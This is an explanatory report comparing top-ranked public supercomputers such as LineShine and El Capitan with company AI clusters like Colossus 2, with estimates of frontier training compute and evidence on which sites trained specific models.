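# Where frontier AI is trained: top-ranked supercomputers, company clusters and government-shared computing

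## What do supercomputer, AI cluster and frontier training run mean?

A supercomputer is a machine in which thousands of processors work together on one problem. Governments and universities own many of the best-known ones and use them mainly for research. Since 1993 a list called the TOP500 has ranked the fastest. LineShine, at China's National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, kept first place in the November 2026 edition (TOP500, 2026). In June it had displaced El Capitan, which the US government uses to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons.

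Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the leading AI models in data centres full of chips designed for AI, rather than on top-ranked supercomputers. A government can therefore own the world's top-ranked supercomputer and have no part in training the most capable models. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place does not make it the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

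Ownership has also shifted towards companies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large AI machines and found that companies' share of their total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but the researchers think the overall split is about right.

Comparing a machine like LineShine with a company's data centre is hard because the TOP500 and the AI industry measure speed differently and use "supercomputer" to mean different things.

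### Operations, speed and precision

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as training a model, while FLOP/s, the number of FLOP a machine does each second, measures its speed. An exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Much of the arithmetic in AI multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's method notes for its database of AI models, counts each such step as two FLOP.

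Manufacturers usually quote a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can finish in one tick of its clock by the number of ticks per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an old Intel processor that ticks 1.5 billion times a second and finishes four operations per tick, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. No program will exceed the peak, and most fall well short of it.

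Any such figure also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits (zeros and ones) used to store each number. More bits make numbers more exact but require more memory and computation. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) explains that simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64 bits for most of their data, while AI needs only 32 and, increasingly often, fewer. Using fewer bits makes calculations much faster. The NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of almost 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre.

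The leading developers publish little about which precision they use today, so identifying it is partly guesswork. Erben and colleagues described 16 bits as the industry standard in 2025, "at least publicly". Epoch AI has since written in its *Methodology*, the notes to its database of data centres, that to the best of its knowledge most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

### What the TOP500 measures

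The TOP500 list comes out twice a year and ranks computers by their performance on LINPACK, a test that the computer scientist Jack Dongarra introduced. The test began as an appendix to a 1979 software manual, where it helped users estimate how long their own problems would take to solve.

The machine has to solve a dense system of *n* linear equations with *n* unknowns, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. The prescribed method takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the time taken. A system of ten million equations needs about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. LineShine, at its official 2.198 exaflop/s, would solve it in roughly five minutes.

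Owners may choose the size of the problem and tune their software, but the arithmetic must be 64-bit throughout. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude programs that find a rough answer in lower precision and then refine it, a shortcut that would better reflect the speed of a machine full of AI chips. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows this method. According to the same TOP500 page, the Linpack score does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

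LINPACK is a very regular problem, so machines run it close to their limits. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak. AI training rarely gets near that share. Entry to the TOP500 list is also voluntary, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a company that submits no results does not appear, however large its machines are.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

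An AI chip is a processor built for the low-precision matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work in training a model. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. GPUs descend from chips for video games and other graphics. When deciding whether to include an unfamiliar chip in their data, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, support for formats such as 16-bit numbers, and memory fast enough to supply those circuits with data.

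One chip is far too small for a large model. sgopaluni's *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing* gives a modest example: a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fills 140 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80. Just running the model takes two chips, which split it and pass intermediate results back and forth. Training takes even more memory and thousands of chips. Each group of chips works through its own portion of the text, then all the groups pool the corrections they computed and update the model before the next step begins. If the links between chips are slow, expensive chips sit idle.

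An AI cluster is a set of AI chips networked well enough for this kind of joint work. A building full of AI chips may not qualify, because some owners leave out the networking that the most demanding AI work needs, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* database. The database was called "AI Supercomputers" until its compilers decided that name was too narrow. Pilz and colleagues use "AI supercomputer" for any sufficiently powerful system of AI chips on one contiguous campus, whether a laboratory or a company owns it. By that definition, a public supercomputer can also be an AI supercomputer if it has the chips.

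An AI data centre is a site, and its definition is looser. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts one or more nearby buildings as a single data centre if they hold AI hardware and share a hardware owner or an operator. As a rule of thumb, nearby means less than 10 km apart, but there is no fixed limit. The buildings need not be networked together, so one data centre may hold a single cluster or several, and its total capacity is only an upper limit on what one training run there could use. Companies seldom disclose how much of a site a run actually uses.

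A cluster's owner and its user can also differ. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, one of the largest sites in the world, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI. A list of owners would count that computing under Oracle, even though Oracle doesn't train the models.

### H100-equivalents

Data centres hold different chips of different ages, so a plain chip count is misleading. Epoch AI converts the count into H100-equivalents by adding up the peak speed of all the chips and dividing by the peak speed of one H100. Its *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

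How a chip compares with an H100 can depend on the numerical precision used. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds, at which an H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. NVIDIA's data sheet gives double that figure because it assumes sparsity, a technique that skips numbers developers have set to zero. As far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training does not use it. For most chips the choice of precision hardly affects the comparison, because halving the bits doubles both the chip's speed and the H100's.

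The choice of precision matters a good deal for some public supercomputers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has 37,632 AMD chips with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and these chips are no faster at 8 bits. Dividing that peak by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 7,283 H100-equivalents, the figure in Epoch AI's records, while dividing it by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 14,600. According to the notes to those records, the unit is not "well defined" and should give a sense of scale only. Two figures in H100-equivalents are comparable only if both use the same precision, and even then they describe theoretical peak speeds.

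### How much computing a training run takes

A frontier training run is the training of a model that is among the most capable of its time. There are two ways to work out its size in FLOP, and they start from different facts. The first needs only the model and its data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on each token, as Erben and colleagues explain. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the software calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

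The formula omits some of the computation used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is small in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

The second formula needs only the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

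Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20–60%. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, and for calculations that have to happen in order. Hardware failures also interrupt training. With 100,000 chips, one occurs about every 30 minutes, but failures seem to reduce utilisation only slightly. During the training of Llama 3, they came every three hours and lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

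A cluster of 100,000 H100s might train one model for 100 days with 16-bit numbers. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half its 8-bit peak, so the cluster's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That total is nine times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and 34 times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and may pose systemic risk. This cluster would reach that threshold in about three days. By the first formula, the total would be enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 57 trillion tokens.

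The result is only moderately sensitive to the assumptions. Utilisation of 30% gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 50% gives 4.3 × 10²⁶. A hundred days is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for current frontier runs. If utilisation held up, switching to 8-bit numbers could nearly double the total, or train the same model in about half the time. When developers disclose the inputs to both formulas, the two results typically agree to within a factor of two. Developers often don't disclose them, and the error can then be much larger. For example, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration, and Epoch AI labels it "speculative", which allows for an error of about 30 times in either direction.

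LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is a measured speed with 64-bit arithmetic, while the cluster's 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is a theoretical peak with 16-bit arithmetic. The cluster's figure is 45 times as large, but because the two were obtained differently, this doesn't show that the cluster is 45 times as fast.

Developers need computing for more than one large training run. A company that gave all of its 100,000 chips to one run for 100 days would have none left to serve its customers during that time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the leading developers' use of computing into research, training and inference. Inference means running finished models, mainly to serve users. Research includes the many smaller experiments that determine how to set up the large run. Training now includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's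 software adjusts it according to how well it did. Each attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model writes, not counting the computing used to adjust the model afterward.

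## Are the top-ranked supercomputers the largest machines for AI?

No, the largest machines for AI belong to companies. El Capitan, the most powerful public supercomputer for AI that researchers knew of in early 2025, has about 3% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. LineShine ranks above El Capitan in the TOP500 but is weaker at AI arithmetic. Public machines had the most AI computing power until about 2023, when companies overtook them. Most of the companies' largest machines have never appeared in the TOP500.

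### The November 2026 list

The same five machines led the list in June and November 2026, and they are the only ones that reach one exaflop/s on LINPACK. The table's last column gives their scores on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark.

| Rank | Machine | Site | LINPACK score (exaflop/s) | Theoretical 64-bit peak (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP score (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 7.92 |
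| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 16.7 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 11.4 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne, United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 11.6 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | none given |

LineShine leads El Capitan by about 21% because it reaches more of its theoretical peak on LINPACK. El Capitan's peak is slightly higher in the June table from TOP500 (2026), but it reached only 64% of that peak, against LineShine's 80%. LineShine also came first on HPCG, a test closer to the data-heavy patterns of real scientific programs. It suits simulation work such as *CerebroSim* (2026), which used it to simulate a brain at the scale of 100 trillion synapses.

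Only 27 of the 500 systems in the November list were new, which TOP500 called the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new systems a year earlier. The newcomers included HANGANG in South Korea, at No. 12, and Lux, which AMD developed with the US Department of Energy. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) lists Lux at No. 14.

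The organisers' short announcement gave no cause for the low count. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), in the Russian computing journal Открытые системы, reports that the organisers noted a shift towards "AI factories", and from record-setting machines towards machines that serve many tasks and users. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) linked the low count to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware. *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру* (2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, also pointed to investment moving into AI factories. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) took the list as a sign of a mature market, in which the leaders keep their places and most of the progress happens lower down the list.

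Money probably explains much of the list's slower growth. Growth has fallen behind the old pace of doubling every two years, and Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, blames budgets much more than technology. Cost estimates from Pilz and colleagues fit that explanation. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines in their data, cost about $600 million each, while xAI's first Colossus cost about $7 billion. Still, nobody in this discussion counted the machines that owners built but never submitted, so a low number of new entries could mean either that owners are building fewer supercomputers or that they are not submitting the ones they build.

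The combined LINPACK score of all 500 systems on the list rose 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews. That is slow growth, equivalent to about 9% a year. HANGANG's score alone equals about two-fifths of the increase.

### Why most AI capacity is absent from the list

The organisers can rank only the machines whose owners submit results, and a company with a large AI cluster has little reason to do so. Running LINPACK takes machine and engineering time that could be used to train a model or serve customers. Pilz and colleagues add that companies can get publicity from a blog post instead, and that many prefer to stay vague about how many machines they have and how large they are, so that competitors learn less about their plans.

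The TOP500 includes plenty of commercial hardware, but not much of the hardware that trains leading AI models. Companies own three of the top ten machines. Two belong to the Italian energy firm Eni, and one, Eagle, belongs to Microsoft. Cloud and telecoms companies, mainly Chinese ones, have also entered many systems lower on the list. Morgan leaves those systems out when analysing the list, arguing that they do no real scientific computing.

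Eagle allows a rough estimate of what a large AI cluster would score. It has the 8-bit peak of about 14,600 H100s and a LINPACK score of 0.561 exaflop/s, or roughly 38 × 10¹² FLOP/s for each H100. The first Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, all of them H100s or the closely related H200. If it ran the test as efficiently as Eagle, it would score between seven and eight exaflop/s, about three and a half times LineShine's score and close to 40% of the combined score of the whole list. Efficiency might drop on a machine so much larger than Eagle, but it would have to drop by more than two-thirds for LineShine to score higher. Colossus is not ranked first mainly because xAI did not enter it, and the test's use of 64-bit arithmetic matters less.

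National rivalry keeps other machines off the list. Pilz and colleagues explain that Chinese owners stopped reporting systems in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid US sanctions. LineShine's entry in June 2026 was therefore a surprise, and no other big Chinese system has followed it. Morgan names two earlier Chinese exascale machines that have no official result, OceanLight in Qingdao and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, and suspects several more exist. Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) reports 18 listed systems for China and 163 for the United States. China has the top machine but ranks only seventh by number of systems. Pilz and colleagues rank it second in the world by AI computing.

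Even for the machines that do appear in the ranking, a 64-bit test is a poor guide to AI performance. It was a better guide when machines that were fast at one precision were usually fast at the others. Then chip designers added circuits that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers, and speeds at 16 and 8 bits rose far above the 64-bit speed.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with Eagle and Fugaku, a Japanese public supercomputer. Eagle ranks No. 7 on the list and Fugaku No. 9, and Eagle's LINPACK score is only 27% higher. But Eagle uses H100s, while Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips built for low precision. At 8-bit precision, Eagle's peak is 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, nearly seven times Fugaku's 4.3 × 10¹⁸.

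### How fast LineShine is for AI

LineShine resembles Fugaku in this respect. It uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), of a Chinese design called the LX2, while the other four exascale machines get most of their speed from GPUs or from chips that combine a GPU with a CPU. LineShine came fourth on HPL-MxP, at 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's score. Switching to mixed precision made LineShine 3.6 times faster and El Capitan 9.2 times faster, a difference that TOP500 attributes to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US El Capitan* concludes that this limits the machine's use for training and running AI models.

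However, the LX2 is an unusual CPU because each of its 304 cores has its own circuits for vector and matrix arithmetic, which work with 16-bit numbers as well as 64-bit ones. Dongarra (2026), who originated the LINPACK test, reports a peak of 60.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s per processor at 64 bits and 241.2 × 10¹² at 16 bits. Going from 64 bits to 16 therefore makes the LX2 four times faster at peak, compared with about fifteen times for El Capitan's chips, judging by Pilz and colleagues' peak figure for that machine.

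These figures are enough to work out LineShine's size in the units of the AI industry. *CerebroSim* describes 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each, which makes 45,360 processors:

45,360 × 241.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

LineShine's 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Frontier, which dates from 2022 and scores far lower on LINPACK, matches about 14,600 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has nine times LineShine's 16-bit peak.

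Eleven thousand H100-equivalents is still a lot of computing power. At 40% utilisation, LineShine could perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, in about 100 days if it did nothing else. That utilisation is normal for GPU clusters but far from assured on such different processors. At the same rate, a run of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 100 days, would take LineShine nearly two and a half years.

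It would also use a lot of electricity. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, or 3.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The first Colossus needed an estimated 300 megawatts, including cooling, for 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 kilowatts each.

### How companies overtook public machines

Because the TOP500 leaves out so much, Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to the start of March 2025, and ran further searches country by country. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract machine names and chip counts from the top results, then removed duplicates and checked every candidate by hand. They also drew on company announcements, Epoch AI's database of notable models and TOP500 entries that listed large numbers of GPUs. They included a machine only if it had at least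 1% of the performance of the leading AI machine at the time it started work.

This produced 501 systems from 2019 onwards, plus 225 older ones. The growth rates are based on the 57 machines that ranked among the world's top ten for AI when they opened.

The dataset's main weakness is its low coverage, which the researchers estimated at 10–20% by comparing their totals with the number of AI chips that manufacturers had produced and that large companies held. Coverage is also uneven. The data include about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and few of the TPUs that Google keeps for its own use. They also include about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the omissions probably make companies look smaller than they are.

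The researchers recorded the following about the leading machine. Performance and H100-equivalents are at 16-bit precision, and costs are in 2025 dollars.

| Date | Leading known AI machine | Owner | Peak (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 3,492 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese public centre | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ | 6,008 | unknown | unknown |
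| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 14,566 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 24,576 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Frontier was still the largest machine for AI in June 2023. A year later, Meta had passed it with a cluster of 24,576 H100s. Nine months after that, Colossus was eight times as large as Meta's cluster and 57 times as large as Summit.

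The date when a company machine first took the lead is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers may have missed an earlier company machine that was larger. The date also depends on the precision used to compare speeds. Eagle's peak is about level with Frontier's at 16 bits but twice as high at 8 bits, because Frontier's chips gain nothing from the lower precision. A ranking by 8-bit speed would have put Microsoft ahead of Frontier as soon as Eagle was running.

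The early public machines also led in a somewhat different activity. The US government built Summit for many kinds of science, and Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest systems of those years were used mostly for research, with no large training runs. They had the most hardware suitable for AI at a time when few people wanted to use that much of it for one model. Companies began to want to do so in the early 2020s, after models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown commercial promise. Better models then attracted users and investors, whose money paid for larger machines.

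From 2019 to March 2025, the performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (uncertainty range 2.5–2.9), and that of the leading public machines by 1.9 (1.6–2.2). Public machines started out larger, but at these rates the ratio of company to public performance rises by about 40% a year, doubling every two years. Public AI machines still grew quickly compared with the top machine on the TOP500, which gained only about 45% a year in 64-bit performance between 1994 and 2023.

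The performance of the leading AI machines overall grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, half from using more chips and half from using better ones. Governments can buy better chips as easily as companies can, but buying 60% more chips every year is harder on a public research budget.

Ownership of the total changed along with ownership of the largest machines. Companies' share doubled to about 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Machines with mixed ownership or substantial public funding made up the rest. One reason is that governments build a few large machines for research, while a big technology company may build dozens because it also has to run its models for millions of users. Открытые системы cites a more recent Epoch AI estimate that five American companies with very large cloud and internet businesses owned 71% of the world's AI computing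 capacity at the end of 2025.

These are shares of ownership, and owners often rent their machines out. A government without a large AI cluster can still buy time on one. Academic researchers can too, but they usually can't afford more than a few thousand chips, even for a short period.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Company machines have since grown faster than the trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the growth rates they had found and projected a leading machine of 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and one million in June 2027, though they noted that company growth rates alone would give higher numbers. By late 2026, Epoch AI's records put Colossus 2 at an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and Stargate Abilene had passed one million. In March 2025, all the American machines in the Pilz dataset totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents, but the dataset lacked most of the country's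 capacity.

Which site is the largest depends on the measure and the date. Epoch AI's pages don't all rank Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana in the same order. The ranking by electrical power can differ from the ranking by computing capacity, because some chips do more arithmetic per watt. Rankings can also change within months, because companies open these sites one building at a time.

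Public supercomputers are far behind on any of these rankings. In March 2025 El Capitan had 22% of the performance of the first Colossus:

0.22 × 200,000 ≈ 44,000 H100-equivalents

44,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 3%

In less than two years, El Capitan went from over a fifth of the size of the largest known company machine to about a thirtieth of the size of Colossus 2, because xAI built a much larger site. LineShine, with 11,000 H100-equivalents, is less than 1% of the size of Colossus 2. Frontier has 7,283 H100-equivalents at 8 bits, about 0.5% of Colossus 2, so a new machine of its size would now be too small to count as an AI supercomputer under the entry rule that Pilz and colleagues used.

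The 3% mixes two precisions, because the 22% compares 16-bit speeds while Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 uses 8-bit speeds. The 3% holds if El Capitan's chips run twice as fast at 8 bits. If they run no faster, as is the case for Frontier's, El Capitan's share would be about 1.5%. LineShine's share is also based on 16-bit speeds and could change at 8 bits. These differences are far too small to close a gap of more than thirty times.

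A bigger problem with this comparison is that El Capitan is one machine, while the estimate for Colossus 2 covers a whole site. Parts of that site may be running experiments or serving users. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

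## Where are frontier models trained, and how much of a site does one run use?

Developers train frontier models on company-owned clusters, and these clusters have far more AI computing power than any public supercomputer. A single run has usually needed only part of the largest cluster of its time. The published estimate is about a tenth, but checks on individual models suggest the share was often larger. The rest of the hardware runs experiments, trains other models and serves users.

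### What Moravec expected in 1998

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing is needed to match a human brain. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

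The fastest supercomputers of 1998 had a few per cent of the computing power that Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, thought was needed to match a human brain. He thought they were "unlikely to be applied to that end", because scientists needed them for physical simulations that cheaper machines couldn't run, and nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of people were available. He expected AI to have to wait until enough computing power arrived "in cheap machines in the 2020s".

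The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one any researcher could get. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. Almost all of the few that existed were at laboratories designing nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency. Moravec expected commercial research to become more important and suggested that maybe "Microsoft or someone else" would give its researchers much more computing power.

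Much of this turned out to be right. The top-ranked public machines still mostly run simulations, and Microsoft did build very large clusters, which OpenAI uses. Moravec also expected "big computers at the factory" to process large training sets, and manufacturers to copy the results into many smaller machines. Developers now similarly train a model once and run many copies. He expected the factory computer to be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot. Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s has about 12,000 times as many chips as it takes to run a model with 70 billion parameters.

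Moravec wrongly forecast that developers would wait for cheap machines. Chips did pass his threshold by the 2020s, at least if one low-precision operation counts as one instruction, since one H100 does almost 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. But developers used many chips, and the hardware of xAI's first Colossus cost about 350 times Moravec's $20 million, before adjusting for inflation. His argument about cost assumed that an expensive machine would produce one artificial human. A company that can copy the trained model to millions of users can justify spending far more on training.

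### The record of training sites

The best public record of which machine trained which model covers the period up to early 2025. Pilz and colleagues tried to identify the machine used for each of the 25 largest training runs known on 1 March 2025. They found a confirmed or plausible machine for 12. They knew of three of these machines only through reports about the training run, and another three fitted the description but were unconfirmed.

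The table below combines some of their matches with a separate estimate for GPT-4.5 from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Where the developer trained it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Microsoft cluster in Iowa | Likely |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | Google's TPUs | Known from reports of the run |
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | June 2024 | NVIDIA's Eos-DFW, at the cloud company CoreWeave | Matching machine, unconfirmed |
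| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | One of two Meta clusters, GenAI 2024a or 2024b | Presumed |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | Oracle's cloud | Cloud known, exact machine unconfirmed |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee | Reported |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona | Epoch AI's estimate |

The dataset also includes a machine labelled as the cluster for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In China, Pilz and colleagues found plausible machines for about two-thirds of the largest runs, including the one for DeepSeek-V3.

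Companies own all the machines in the table. Of the 25 runs, the researchers think only Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, used a public supercomputer, Leonardo in Italy.

The 13 runs with no identified machine include OpenAI's GPT-4o and all three Anthropic models on the list: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these runs could have used public machines, but that seems unlikely for most of them, because a public laboratory that hosted one of the world's largest training runs would have had strong reason to announce it.

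Several kinds of disclosure help narrow down where the leading models of 2026 were trained. In May 2026, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud business its "primary cloud provider and training partner". It had also agreed to use Google's TPUs, as well as the GPUs in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. xAI trained Grok-3 on Colossus 1, but Anthropic is now the machine's listed user. OpenAI has disclosed its total computing capacity as a power figure, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses that figure to estimate how many chips OpenAI has.

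Epoch AI also records who owns and uses each of the largest AI data centres. It lists Anthropic as the user of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, and OpenAI and Microsoft as the users of Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Meta owns and uses the Prometheus site.

None of this shows where a particular Claude or GPT-6 model was trained. The record lists Anthropic as a user of six sites, which belong to three different owners, and any of these sites might be used for training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. A user's name is much better evidence of where a model was trained when the company has only one large site, as xAI did when it trained Grok-3.

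### How much of the largest machine a run needs

Pilz and colleagues compared the largest training runs with the largest company machines from 2019 to 2025. The machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the runs needed. To work out what a run needed, the researchers rearranged the hardware formula for training compute:

Performance needed = training compute ÷ (duration in seconds × utilisation)

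They used the reported duration where there was one, and otherwise estimated it from the trend in the duration of large runs. They assumed 40% utilisation throughout.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the calculation is:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

That equals the peak 16-bit performance of about 11,000 H100s. Meta's GenAI 2024a, the largest known company machine in June 2024, had 24,576 of them. By this estimate, the run needed about 45% of that machine.

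Some of the discrepancy comes from numerical precision. Records of training runs omit the precision used, so Pilz and colleagues credited each machine with its highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, a 16-bit run that used every chip in an H100 cluster would appear to need only half of it. Measured this way, the Llama run needed about 23% of Meta's cluster. If most of the runs used 16-bit numbers on chips like the H100, the tenfold gap in performance was only about a fivefold gap in the number of chips.

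The dates matter too, because the largest machine keeps getting larger. The researchers estimated when a run began by subtracting its duration from the model's publication date. This gives too late a start if the developer doesn't publish the model as soon as training ends, and testing and further preparation can take months. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably lasted from May to September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until February 2025. The method would therefore put the start of that run at least four months too late. The leading company machine grew about threefold each year on this measure, so it would have become about 1.4 times as large in those four months.

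The gap is proportional to the assumed utilisation of 40%, so a true figure of 20% would cut it from ten to five, and 60% would raise it to fifteen. Missing data could also widen or narrow the gap. Pilz and colleagues had no record of many company machines, some of which may have been larger than the ones they found. Their 25 largest runs don't include GPT-4.5, and developers may have done larger runs without reporting them.

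GPT-4.5 is the clearest evidence that one training run can fill a large site. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's record had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 100,000 in September, so the run needed the equivalent of at least 40% of the largest site at the time, and perhaps all of it. GPT-4.5's own site, Goodyear, had about 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, when Epoch AI's record of it begins. If Goodyear was about that size during training, the run used most or all of it.

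The tenfold figure also compares the largest training run by any company with the largest machine owned by any company, so a developer with a smaller cluster might still have had to use nearly all of it. Peak speed includes every chip on a campus, even where the network is too slow for them all to work on one model. Adding a suitable network usually costs 10–20% of the price of the whole system, so this obstacle is fairly easy to remove.

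The trend is more reliable than the figure of ten, because errors that affect every year equally don't change it. The compute used in the largest runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024. Runs got about 1.4 times longer each year, so the performance they needed should have grown by a factor of about 3.0 a year. Pilz and colleagues calculated 3.4 from the individual runs, compared with 3.0 for the performance of the leading company machines. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), so there is no good evidence that the performance runs needed was growing faster than the performance of the machines.

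### Runs and sites since early 2025

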